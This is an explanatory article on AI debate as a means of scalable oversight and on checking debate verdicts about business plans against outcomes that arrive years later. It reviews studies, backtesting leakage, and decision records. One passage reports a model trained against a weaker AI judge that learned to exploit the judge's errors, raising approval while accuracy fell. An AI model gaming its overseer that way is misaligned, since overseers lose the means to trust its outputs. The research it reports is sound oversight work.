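# Scoring debates over plans and strategies against delayed real-world outcomes

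## What a debate over a plan decides and why its verdict is hard to check

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or another AI model, gives a verdict for one of them. AI safety researchers study debate as one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors. The question can be one of fact, such as whether a piece of code works, or a choice between two plans. If it is a choice between plans, the judge has to name the sounder one before anyone has carried out either. Events over the following years may seem to prove the verdict right or wrong, but how far they can do so depends on luck, the available evidence and the people who review it. Decision researchers and statisticians were working on these problems long before AI debate existed.

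### Two debaters and a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. Two agents see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards an agent only for winning. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie in this game, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical claim. Where this holds, honesty is the better strategy, and a judge who could not have found the answer alone can recognise it because a capable opponent attacks every weak point. A weaker judge can therefore supervise stronger systems.

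The first example in "AI safety via debate" is a choice of plan. Asked where to go on holiday, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The agents follow one line of argument, each picking the strongest reply available, rather than listing everything relevant to the choice. The judge therefore reads a short exchange instead of the whole tree of possible arguments. OpenAI, which employed all three authors, explained to a general audience that the dispute narrows to simpler and simpler factual questions until one is simple enough to judge directly.

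Theorists have made this narrowing precise. Irving and colleagues drew an analogy with complexity theory, in which a judge limited to fast computation can check a solution to any problem in the class NP unaided, and can settle any problem in PSPACE with the help of two perfect debaters. PSPACE contains NP and probably far more. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked case. Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified because most correct papers in the field support it, putting the share at two thirds. If no more than half do, she has misdescribed at least one sixth of all the papers, so if Bob picks a paper at random from her two thirds, he has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of finding one she misdescribed. If she claims only 50 supporting papers out of 99, a single error would overturn her conclusion, and under the paper's rules Bob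 wins by showing this.

Both arguments end at a claim that a person can judge correctly. According to Li and colleagues, all earlier theory models that person as a black-box oracle, which returns an answer to each simple question. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes a related assumption in the literature on scalable oversight, which generally deals with problems whose structure provides some way to certify a correct solution. These assumptions fit a claim about the length of a passport queue, which anyone can look up, but not a claim about demand for a product in four years' time, which nobody can check yet.

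### Experiments on questions with known answers

Experimenters have mostly used tasks where the assumption holds. Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits, with a weak image classifier as the judge. The classifier saw only six pixels of each image, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose which pixels to reveal. They could measure this accuracy because every image was labeled with the correct digit. Later experiments used harder questions and human judges, but the correct answers were still known.

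*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had already checked against journal articles. Half of its 68 judges held mainstream views on the pandemic and half held sceptical ones. Each judge marked a claim true or false and stated a confidence, then went through three rounds with AI advisers and answered again. In the debate sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides. In the comparison sessions, known as consultancy, a single copy argued for an assigned side that was right about half the time. Across 448 sessions of each type, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

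Most of debate's advantage came from the mainstream judges, whose accuracy fell from 63.4% to about 56% when they heard a lone consultant. Among sceptics, the gap between the two methods was too small to rule out chance. Debate also left judges with more realistic confidence. Their Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the result coded 0 or 1, was 0.231 against 0.335 for consultancy, where lower is better. Debate judges did only a little better than someone who said 50% every time, who would score 0.25. Rahman and colleagues screened for claims that reliable sources could verify and whose truth would not shift much with time, and a claim about what a factory will earn in five years meets neither condition.

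Carro, Mester and colleagues (October 2026) found the gain for human judges again, from a lower starting point, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technical developments, and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue each pair. They split 507 human participants across five conditions, and about half began with a false general belief about the topic, by design. People who read a debate and then judged the same statements again went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, while consultancy brought no gain (51.3% to 48.8%). Pooling several people's answers, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3% correct.

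AI judges did not follow the same pattern. Without any planted belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues caution that their task was hard only because its content was unfamiliar, that it required little multi-step reasoning, and that no outside expert had verified the statements they wrote. Planning is mostly multi-step reasoning, so the encouraging human result may not carry over to debates over plans.

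A third group asked whether debate could supply reward labels, the grades a model learns from during training. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 abstract visual puzzles, all of which a program can mark. A stronger model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of the five pairings of debater and judge they tested, debate raised the judge's macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, mainly because judges stopped endorsing wrong solutions. In the other two, debate made no measurable difference.

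Debate worked in the pairings that met two conditions: the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objection for itself. In one failed pairing, the judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% after a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues advise testing for both conditions before using debate for labelling. Testing for the first requires an answer key. Elasky and colleagues would eventually like to extend debate to areas including long-horizon planning, but they did not test it there.

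With an answer key, researchers can also detect a failure that would otherwise look like progress. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI judge supplying the reward. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, because the model was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then held. They used the correct answers only to measure this, and they point out that debate is most needed on tasks that have no answer key. On such a task, the people running the training would see the judge's approval rise but have no measure of accuracy to compare it with.

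### A plan has no answer key

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) staged debates on 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions of opinion. These questions had no correct answers, so they reported how often each debater won instead of the judge's accuracy. In about 85% of repeated debates, their AI judge picked the same side of a question whoever argued it, and they suspected that it was largely following its own prior beliefs. Without correct answers to compare against, they could not tell from these results whether the judge was reliable or just stubborn.

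The debates most similar to debates over plans come from *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), in which ten AI models debated one another on policy motions in 60 debates. A panel of AI judges decided who won. The judges disagreed with one another, and the same judge sometimes gave different verdicts on identical debates. The side opposing the motion won about 70% of the time, although the motions were meant to be balanced. Prasad and Nguyen concluded that they could not say for certain who had won without extensive judging by human experts. The debaters' own estimates did not settle the question either, because both sides put their chance of winning above 75% in 61.7% of the debates.

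A manufacturer that cannot keep up with orders for its best product could build a second plant (plan A) or license the design to another manufacturer and collect royalties (plan B). Two AI systems debate the plans before a judge, the judge decides for plan A, and the company builds the plant. The company will know in five years what the plant has earned.

Some claims in this debate can be checked on the day, such as the builder's quotation or the finances of the likely licensee. The most important claims cannot, because they concern future demand, future costs and what competitors will do. Irving and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin. They also noted that their method for debating a simulated process step by step works only when the process involves no chance. The company will see an outcome,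 but only after five years and only for the plan it chooses.

### Soundness and success

The judge's verdict is on a plan's soundness, which is how good the plan is given what people could know when they chose it. Success depends on the outcome, which is what people observe after carrying out the plan, measured by a rule fixed in advance. Soundness and success often differ. Nextgov's *Good decision, bad outcome* (2022) discusses the policy scholar Richard Zeckhauser's maxim that good decisions sometimes have poor outcomes. In its example, the forecast gives a 95% chance of rain, so taking an umbrella is sensible, but on one such day in twenty it stays dry and the umbrella isn't needed. Rotterdam School of Management's *Focus on process and you'll get better outcomes* gives the opposite case, in which someone bets the household savings on black at roulette and doubles them. For the second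 plant, the distinction gives four possibilities.

| | The plan succeeded | The plan failed |
|---|---|---|
| **The plan was sound** | The company studied demand with care, and the customers came. | The company studied demand with care, and a trade ban that nobody could have foreseen closed its main market. |
| **The plan was unsound** | The company guessed at demand, and a rival's sudden bankruptcy sent it customers. | The company guessed at demand, and the customers never came. |

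Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, calls an unsound plan that succeeds "dumb luck." It suggests this may be the worst of the four combinations of plan quality and outcome, because people conclude that they deserved the result and keep making decisions the same way. A judge trained only on results would likewise learn to treat unsound plans as good when they happened to succeed.

A plan's outcome is weak evidence of whether the plan was sound, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose half of all plans are sound, and that sound plans succeed 70% of the time and unsound ones 40% of the time. Out of 100 plans, 35 are sound and succeed, and 20 are unsound and succeed. A plan that succeeded therefore has a 35/55 chance of having been sound, or about 64%, compared with 50% before the result was known. A plan that failed still has a one in three chance of having been sound.

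### What stands in the way of a check

Luck is the first reason the manufacturer will find the verdict hard to check. If the plant loses money after a recession, the directors cannot tell from the loss alone whether the judge was wrong or the company was unlucky, and they have only one plant to learn from.

People who review a decision afterwards are also unreliable. Outcome bias leads them to rate the same decision higher or lower because of how it turned out. Psychologists have measured this in experiments that vary only the reported result. Hindsight bias leads people who know the result to believe it was more predictable than it was. A director reviewing the loss-making plant is likely to find the case for it weaker than it looked at the time, and to remember having had doubts.

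The verdict is also hard to check because it compared two plans, and the company's accounts will show results only for the one it chose. Nobody ever observes the rejected plan's counterfactual outcome, meaning what it would have produced. The plant may earn a healthy profit and still have been the worse choice, if the licence would have earned more. It may also have been the better choice despite losing money, if the licensee would have gone bankrupt and the design been lost with it.

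Delay makes all of this harder to correct, because the judge in this debate would wait five years for a single result. By then the company will probably have replaced the AI model that gave the verdict, perhaps several times, and the market will have changed.

The company could still give the judge feedback in three ways. It can wait for the outcome and compare the plant's earnings with a target set before building. It can ask the judge and the debaters for probabilities on events that will be resolved sooner, such as whether the plant opens on schedule, and grade them with a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. Or it can commission a decision audit, in which reviewers assess how well the judge weighed the evidence and arguments available at the time.

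## Recording the verdict before the outcome is known

All three kinds of feedback depend on a decision-time record, which is a frozen file of the evidence, arguments, verdict and predictions as they stood when the manufacturer made its choice. The manufacturer has to create this record before any results arrive, because in five years nobody will remember exactly what the judge had read, how confident it was or what would have counted as failure, and hindsight bias will distort people's guesses.

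### What goes into the record

The file contains every document the debaters could cite, the full transcript, and the name and version of each AI model. Without the documents, a later reviewer cannot tell whether a judge overlooked a warning or never received it.

The verdict needs a probability, because a judge who was 55% sure of plan A and one who was 95% sure should get different scores if that plan fails. The probability has to refer to a result the company can check in its accounts. The claim "Plan A is sounder" can't be checked that way, so the judge also states how likely each plan is to reach the same financial target. The company will be able to score only the forecast for the plan it carries out.

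Forecasting researchers have worked out how to word such targets. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) attach a rule to every question that names the source of the answer. One question asks whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter, and the Office for National Statistics release of 13 August settles it. The choice of source and the treatment of postponement can decide who wins. Wang and colleagues matched 21 of their questions to contracts on the same events at Polymarket, a prediction market, and found that 19 of the contracts differed from their questions on at least one of these points.

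They drop a question if nobody can establish its outcome. A company should be slower to drop one, because failing plans are the ones that managers abandon, merge or redefine. If an abandoned plant counted as unresolved, the judge's record would consist mostly of plans that survived.

The last item is a fingerprint of the file, a string of 64 characters computed with a standard function called SHA-256. Changing even one comma in the file produces a different string. The company gives the string to an outsider, who can use it years later to confirm that the file is the original without having held a copy. The company could still submit ten records with different verdicts and later produce the one that looks best, so it also needs a numbered log of every record.

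For the plant or the licence, with invented figures, the record might read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Build a second plant (A) or license the design (B), 1 March 2027 |
| Evidence | Order book, demand study, builder's quotation and the licensee's accounts, as received by 26 February 2027 |
| Debate | Full transcript, instructions, and model versions of both debaters and the judge |
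| Verdict | Plan A is sounder |
| Forecasts | 60% that A reaches the target if the company builds; 45% that B reaches it if the company licenses |
| Target | At least $12 million added to operating profit in 2031, after a 10% charge on the money invested |
| For and against | Reaching the target counts for the verdict, and missing it counts against |
| Source and date | Audited accounts for 2031, due by 30 April 2032 |
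| Unresolved cases | Closing or abandoning the plant counts as a miss. If a buyer takes over the company before 2031 and stops reporting the plant's results, the forecast is void. |
| Fingerprint | SHA-256 string lodged with an outside law firm on 1 March 2027 |

*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can predict share price moves from company news. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and code with a SHA-256 fingerprint, sealed the 2026 prices behind a software lock that they opened once, and logged every variant they tried. Their own model's readings had a correlation of 0.065 with the day's price moves in the last quarter of 2025, the data they had used to choose among variants. On the sealed data the correlation fell to 0.020, too small to distinguish from chance. Trading rules that had looked excellent on the 2025 data also failed.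 Without the seal, the researchers could have kept adjusting the analysis until something worked.

### RouteCast: a plan as a series of forecasts

The record above will produce its one result in 2032. *From Checker to Forecaster* (Manchuliantsau, 2026) describes RouteCast, a protocol that divides a plan into steps that can succeed or fail separately. Each step has an actor, supporting evidence, a success threshold, a "kill condition" under which the company should stop, a probability, a cost and, where possible, a window in which the result will be known. The plan for the second plant might have three steps.

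| Step | Success threshold and window | Stop if | Probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the site | Building permit by 31 December 2027 | The appeal fails | 95% | $1 million |
| Build | First saleable product by 30 June 2029 | The expected cost passes $42 million | 85% | $30 million |
| Fill the plant | 75% of capacity by 31 December 2030 | Orders stay below 40% of capacity in mid-2030 | 75% | $4 million |

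RouteCast values such a plan by working backwards, so that the company pays for a step only if the earlier ones have succeeded. With step costs c, probabilities p and a final value V, the formula for three steps is

EV = −c₁ + p₁(−c₂ + p₂(−c₃ + p₃V)).

If a full plant is worth $80 million, the expected value is −1 + 0.95 × (−30 + 0.85 × (−4 + 0.75 × 80)), or about $15.7 million. If the company had to commit all $35 million at the start, the expected value would be about $13.5 million, and the difference is the value of the option to stop.

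AI models may propose the steps and find the evidence, but fixed code calculates the ranking. The code starts from a probability in a frozen table of comparable cases and multiplies it by a factor between 0.3 and 1.5. Supporting evidence raises the factor and contradicting evidence lowers it, with each further item counting for less. A persuasive essay therefore cannot change the number directly, but a model can still influence it by leaving out a risky step or, as Manchuliantsau acknowledges, by classifying a step under a favorable set of comparable cases.

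### The pilot on 21 start-ups

Manchuliantsau tried the protocol on 26 companies that went through the start-up programme Y Combinator between 2012 and 2014. The descriptions were meant to contain only what was public at the time. Five companies had mixed outcomes and were excluded from the analysis, leaving six successes and 15 failures. The RouteCast scores were frozen, with a SHA-256 fingerprint, before anyone matched them to the outcomes. The pilot measured AUC, the chance that a scorer ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

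| Scorer | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| RouteCast, whole-company score | 0.756 | 0.471 to 0.980 |
| Simple fixed formula | 0.700 | 0.406 to 0.948 |
| AI judge without company names | 0.678 | 0.419 to 0.897 |
| AI judge with company names | 0.761 | 0.515 to 0.944 |

The interval for RouteCast's AUC runs from slightly worse than guessing to almost perfect. The six successes and 15 failures form 90 pairs of one success and one failure, of which RouteCast ordered about 68 correctly and the blinded judge about 61. Each success appears in 15 pairs, so moving one successful company from the top of a ranking to the bottom changes the AUC by 0.17, about twice the gap between the two scorers. The sample is too small to rank the four scorers, though it can show that the procedure runs and expose faults in it.

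The AUC of 0.756 came from scoring each company as a whole. When Manchuliantsau split the same descriptions into steps in a preregistered analysis, the AUC was 0.144 lower, with an interval from 0.471 lower to 0.176 higher. Multiplying the step probabilities gave an AUC of 0.333, partly because ambitious companies had more steps and every extra step lowered the product. The pilot therefore offers no evidence that dividing a plan into steps improves the ranking, although scoring steps still produces earlier results for each company and shows where a plan went wrong.

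The judge that saw company names did better than the blinded one, as we would expect if it remembered what happened to the companies, but the difference is too small to establish this. The paper's list of cases is another reason to suspect it, because it marks four of the six successes as recognisable but only two of the 15 failures. A scorer that ranked the recognisable companies first and guessed about the rest would have an expected AUC of 0.767, higher than any in the table.

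Manchuliantsau is developing a commercial version of the protocol through Dynamic Resonance, and so has an interest in its success. The paper does report the unfavourable result on steps, and it does not claim that the protocol produces calibrated probabilities or better decisions. It plans a test on new cases, with results due after 30, 90 and 180 days.

### Waiting for new cases or replaying old ones

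The pilot was a backtest, which judges past decisions whose results are known, using only information from before the decisions were made. *RehearsalBench* is also a backtest, covering 33 disguised changes at real organisations. The alternative is a prospective test, which records verdicts on new cases and then waits for the outcomes. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) call prospective testing the gold standard, but explain that researchers use backtests because outcomes can take months or years to arrive.

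Waiting for the real outcome is practical when it comes quickly. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) used 30 technology projects still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Over 72 hours in the autumn of 2025, AI models and people judged which project in each pair would raise more, or ranked all 30. The researchers publicly archived the predictions before the campaigns closed. No model could have memorised the final totals, because they did not exist yet. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordered 79% of pairs correctly, compared with 67% for the best of three trained investors and 56% for a crowd of 346 managers.

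With only 30 projects, even the gap between Gemini and the best investor could be due to chance (p = 0.063). The test was also easier to score than a debate over plans, because both projects in a pair went ahead and Csaszar and colleagues saw both results within weeks.

One compromise is to backtest on events after a model's training cutoff, the date its training data end. Wang and colleagues set 287 questions as of 1 July 2026, after the stated or estimated cutoffs of the eight main models they tested, and scored the answers that autumn. Without access to documents, the best model scored 55.0 on a scale where answering 50% every time scores 50, so none seemed to have learned the outcomes in training.

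The compromise does not work for five-year plans. A plan chosen in 2021 has a five-year result in 2026, but a judge with no knowledge of the intervening years would have to be a model from 2021, which would be far weaker than any judge the company would use now. For long plans, the company must therefore either wait for the outcome or test a judge that may already know it.

### How the answer gets into a backtest

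Look-ahead leakage occurs when information about the outcome reaches a judge who is not supposed to have it. The most direct source is a model judge's training data. If the data include later news, they may cover what happened to the company, or a recession that determined how every plant in the industry fared.

Search results can also leak later information. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to dates before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became widely known only with the pandemic. The pages were old, but their ranking appeared to reflect later events. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by using an archive of pages captured before the forecast date. They also had an AI reviewer check about 300,000 pages from the live web without seeing the question or the answer. The reviewer withheld 16% of them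 because it judged that they contained later information.

Even the choice of cases can reveal their outcomes. Paleka and colleagues imagine a 2025 backtest that includes a question from 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows the date of the test can infer that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been confirmed until 2026. Similarly, if a 2026 test includes a ten-year business plan from 2020 with a final result, the plan must have ended early, which usually means it failed.

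The training cutoff is not a reliable barrier either. Developers publish it as a guide for users, and some models seem to contain information about later events. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a margin of a few months, or using the model's release date as the limit.

### Measuring what the judge remembers

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026; first drafted December 2025) devised a direct test of memory in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, but no news, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down that day. The model could also answer "unknown". The total probability it assigned to "up" and "down" is its lookahead propensity, a measure of its apparent recall of the result.

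The model gave a probability of about 0.9999 that Kodak's shares would rise on 29 July 2020. Kodak had announced a government loan to make drug ingredients the day before, and its shares rose by as much as 318%. In a backtest that used the loan announcement as the prompt for a forecast, the model would have received credit for insight it might not have. Across companies, the measure was high for dates before the model's cutoff in December 2023 and almost zero in 2024.

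A model may remember a result without using it in a forecast, so Gao and colleagues tested whether forecasts worked better where their measure of recall was high. They compared forecasts from about 91,000 headlines with the next day's returns. Rating a headline one step more favorably went with a return 0.14 percentage points higher where the model remembered nothing, and 0.30 points higher where it seemed certain of the result. An increase of one standard deviation in the measure strengthened the link between forecasts and returns by about 32% of its average size. In a second test, on companies' investment spending, the figure was 12%.

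The extra accuracy was no longer statistically significant after the cutoff, as expected if the model had been remembering outcomes. However, this check is weak because the measure was near zero for every company in 2024, which left the regression almost no variation. The headlines still predicted returns in 2024, so the model also had some real skill.

Comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff is a simpler check for leakage, but a misleading one, as Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*. They scored five leading models only on questions settled after their cutoffs, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older of these questions, a pattern that testers usually read as leakage. Models legitimately know more about the period just before their cutoff, and this knowledge becomes less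 useful over time. Zhang and Stadie prove that testers cannot separate leakage from this effect, or from skill, using scores alone. They need an outside reference, such as a comparable model known to be free of leakage on the same questions, or a sudden jump in error exactly at a known cutoff.

Under the Brier score, a little leakage removes a disproportionate share of the error. Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would give a 40% chance to an event that happened. Its score would be (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. If a faint memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls by three quarters, to 0.09. In general, if memory moves the forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth, the score falls by a fraction 1 − (1 − w)².

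Zhang and Stadie tested the effect of leakage by comparing two copies of one model, trained on the same documents except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. Leakage improved that copy's scores 13 times as much on the hardest fifth of questions as on the easiest fifth. In a backtest of plans, the hardest questions are the surprising successes and failures, where it matters most to test a judge's skill.

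Tests of leading models showed one clear sign of leakage, in GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff. The tests of the other models could have missed smaller effects.

### Why removing names is not enough

Models can often recognize a case even after it has been disguised. Dehkordi and colleagues removed names, stock symbols, people, dates and price moves from news items, then asked each model to pick the company from four of similar size in the same industry. The commercial models were right 62% to 74% of the time, compared with 28% for a guess based only on how much news each company usually received. Details that remain in the text, such as a drug approval or a number of stores, can be enough to identify a company.

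A model can recognise a company without remembering what happened to it. Restoring the names did not improve the strongest commercial model's forecasts, which suggests that its results did not come from memory of the companies. But a tester who has only removed the names cannot rule out memory as the source of the results, and Gao and colleagues argue that masking the names leaves that memory in place.

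Disguise can work when little identifying detail remains. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a stock-trading benchmark, replaced stock symbols and calendar dates with aliases, and ten attempts to undo the disguise recovered both the symbol and the date in at most 1.5% of cases. A debate over a plan is harder to disguise, because the details that identify the company are often the evidence. A judge cannot assess demand for a second plant without knowing the product, the market and the year. A tester can at least check each disguised case. In *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025), a model tries to name the company, industry and date, and a text passes only if the model identifies neither the company nor the date.

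The manufacturer's old board papers were probably never published, so a judge is unlikely to have read how those decisions turned out. Researchers who work with public companies lack this advantage. The manufacturer can check by giving the judge only the company's name, the plan and the year, and asking whether the plan succeeded, with "unknown" as an allowed answer. But even a judge that doesn't know how an expansion plan from late 2019 turned out knows that a pandemic followed. The company can use old decisions to find faults in its debate procedure, but it has to start filing records now and wait for the outcomes to get evidence that the judge can assess plans whose results aren't yet known.

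## Checking verdicts against how the plans turned out

Once a company has recorded the verdicts and the plans' financial results, it can count how often they agree. To learn whether the debates helped, it also needs to know what the same judge would have decided without them. A direct experiment would have one judge choose between pairs of plans that both went ahead, with and without a debate, and then wait for the results. The closest studies each do part of this.

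### A debate over 259 start-ups

*DIALECTIC* (Bae, Malberg and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that debates whether a venture capital fund should invest in a start-up. The AI model GPT-5-mini collects facts about the company by working through a tree of questions on its team, product and market, then writes arguments for and against investing. A critic attacks each argument, an evaluator scores it on 14 criteria, such as whether its premises are believable, and a refiner rewrites it. The system keeps the best-scoring arguments on each side and repeats the cycle. It then adds up the evaluator's scores for each side and recommends investing if the total in favour, relative to the total against, passes a threshold the fund can set.

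The test used 259 European start-ups that five funds had put on their watchlists in 2021. Bae and colleagues counted a start-up as successful if it had raised a Series A round, the round after seed funding, or a later one by 1 September 2025. A quarter had done so. Start-ups that the funds turned down could still raise money elsewhere, so the researchers could see what happened to them as well as to the few that the funds backed. The manufacturer, in contrast, will never find out how the licence it turned down would have worked out.

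Bae and colleagues tuned DIALECTIC on 129 of the companies and tested it on the other 130. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of an investor's chosen companies that succeed, and recall is the share of all successful companies that the investor chooses. As the investor works down the ranking, recall rises and precision usually falls. The area averages precision over the whole ranking. If the ranking is random, about 25% of the chosen companies succeed wherever the investor stops, so the area is about 0.25. DIALECTIC scored 0.2422 on the test companies, no better than chance. It scored higher on the tuning companies, perhaps because the chosen settings happened to suit them.

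The researchers conclude that the system matches the precision of human investors. That precision is easy to match, because the funds had invested in only six of the 259 companies, and two of those six succeeded. Someone picking six at random would find at least two successes about 47% of the time. GPT-5-mini reached similar precision with a single plain prompt.

On the tuning companies, the evaluator's scores kept rising as the system criticised and rewrote its arguments over more rounds, and the arguments cited more facts. But predictions improved only up to the second round and got worse from the third, so a developer who watched only the argument scores would have kept adding rounds. Bae and colleagues suspect that the extra rewriting made the arguments repetitive or let them drift.

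The sample also has problems. Filtering removed more than 90% of the companies on the watchlists, mostly because their records were incomplete or their dates did not fit, and the last two filters raised the share of successes from 18.7% to 25.1%. The remaining companies had unequal time to succeed. One that raised seed money in early 2021 had more than four years to reach its next round, while one that did so in February 2023 had two and a half. Bae and colleagues warn that the plain prompt may have benefited from GPT-5-mini's memory of the companies. The same model ran DIALECTIC's debates and saw the companies' names, so memory could have helped DIALECTIC too, though its chance-level score suggests that any help was small.

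### Portfolios chosen by debate

In *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading*, Huang, Alrassan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents debate how to divide money among a set of shares. Each agent had a speciality, such as company valuations or the risk of loss. The agents proposed portfolios, criticised one another's proposals and revised their own. A judge then settled on a final portfolio, which a simulated fund held for three months at real historical prices. The largest experiments used 35 scenarios from 12 quarters between 2021 and 2025.

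One experiment comes close to comparing portfolios chosen with and without debate. The researchers either averaged three agents' portfolios or had the agents go through a round of criticism and revision before a judge decided.

| Mean over 35 scenarios | Plain average | Debate and judge |
|---|---|---|
| Return over the quarter | 4.63% | 4.47% |
| Sharpe ratio (return relative to volatility) | 1.07 | 1.01 |
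| Largest fall from a peak | 9.33% | 8.88% |
| Money left in cash | 7.51% | 12.63% |

Debate did not raise returns. It made the portfolios slightly less volatile (p < 0.01) and reduced the largest losses, though the second effect was significant only at a lenient threshold of p < 0.15. Part of this reduction in risk came from holding more cash, which an investor can do without a debate. Only the debating agents had a judge, so the experiment can't separate the effect of debate from the effect of the judge. Across 455 runs of several experiments, debated portfolios beat the simplest alternative, putting an equal amount in every share, only 33% of the time.

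Huang and colleagues also had GPT-5 grade the agents' reasoning on its logic, evidence, causal claims and treatment of alternatives, without showing it the results. Over 210 runs, the grades had a correlation of 0.07 with the Sharpe ratio and 0.03 with returns, neither distinguishable from zero. These low correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the grades barely varied in these runs (mean 0.837, standard deviation 0.023) and so could not predict much. Comparing prompts is a better test, and more elaborate prompts raised the average grade from 0.72 to 0.84 without consistently improving returns.

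The agents tended to abandon their positions once others had criticised them. One experiment with two agents limited how far each could revise when their portfolios converged too fast. The Sharpe ratio rose by 0.14 (p = 0.028), but the gain disappeared with a third agent.

In a smaller experiment in the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet debated GPT-5-mini over 17 scenarios. In ten of them, the agents' portfolios did not follow from their own reasoning. The published average return is −1.11%, with a worst case of −70.10%. The worst case cannot be right, because the largest fall from a peak in any of the scenarios was 16.39%. This makes the average unreliable too. In all these experiments, the models may also have remembered from training how the shares performed.

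### Ranking projects that are still raising money

The models in the Kickstarter tournament could not have remembered the outcomes, because they ranked campaigns that were still running. Csaszar and colleagues mainly measured rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order matches the final order of funds raised and 0 when the two are unrelated. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. The three trained investors scored between 0.04 and 0.45, and the combined ranking of the 346 managers scored 0.19.

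Each model compared all 435 possible pairs of projects twice, with the order of presentation reversed the second time. The resulting 870 comparisons rest on only 30 outcomes, so one campaign that unexpectedly succeeded could change the right answer to as many as 58 comparisons. Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test for the models on 26 further projects and found somewhat lower correlations. The models' standings in the two tests correlated at 0.54, so which model is best is less certain than the gap between the leading models and the managers.

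Each model wrote its own analysis and then chose, with no debate over the projects. Csaszar and colleagues combined rankings afterwards, but the combinations rarely beat the best model alone. Gemini's ranking combined with the best investor's scored 0.67, compared with 0.74 for Gemini's alone.

The tournament could easily include a debate. A judge could read two project summaries and choose, then hear a debate and choose again. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) provides a larger set of choices where both results are known. Each of its 1,585 test examples pairs two research ideas and records which one worked better on the same benchmarks. A follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), trains small models to predict the better idea directly. Debaters could argue over these pairs too, although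 a judge might already have read the published results. The 2025 study also used some unpublished projects, which avoid this problem.

### The same forecasters with and without discussion

Forecasting researchers have come closer to a controlled comparison, but with questions about events instead of plans. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) had groups of three models forecast 202 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) compared three independent copies of Claude Opus 4.6 with three that criticised one another's answers, using 100 Polymarket questions settled after the model's training cutoff. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) used 375 Polymarket questions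 and varied whether the agents saw the same documents. Lower scores are better in all three studies.

| Study | Forecasters | Measure | Without discussion | With discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and Schramm | Three different models, same information | Log loss | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Schneider and Schramm | Three copies of one model, same information | Log loss | 0.525 | 0.545 |
| Nechepurenko and Shuvalov | Three copies of one model | Brier score | 0.159 | 0.170 |
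| Li and colleagues | One model alone, or a standard debate | Brier score | 0.201 | 0.202 |
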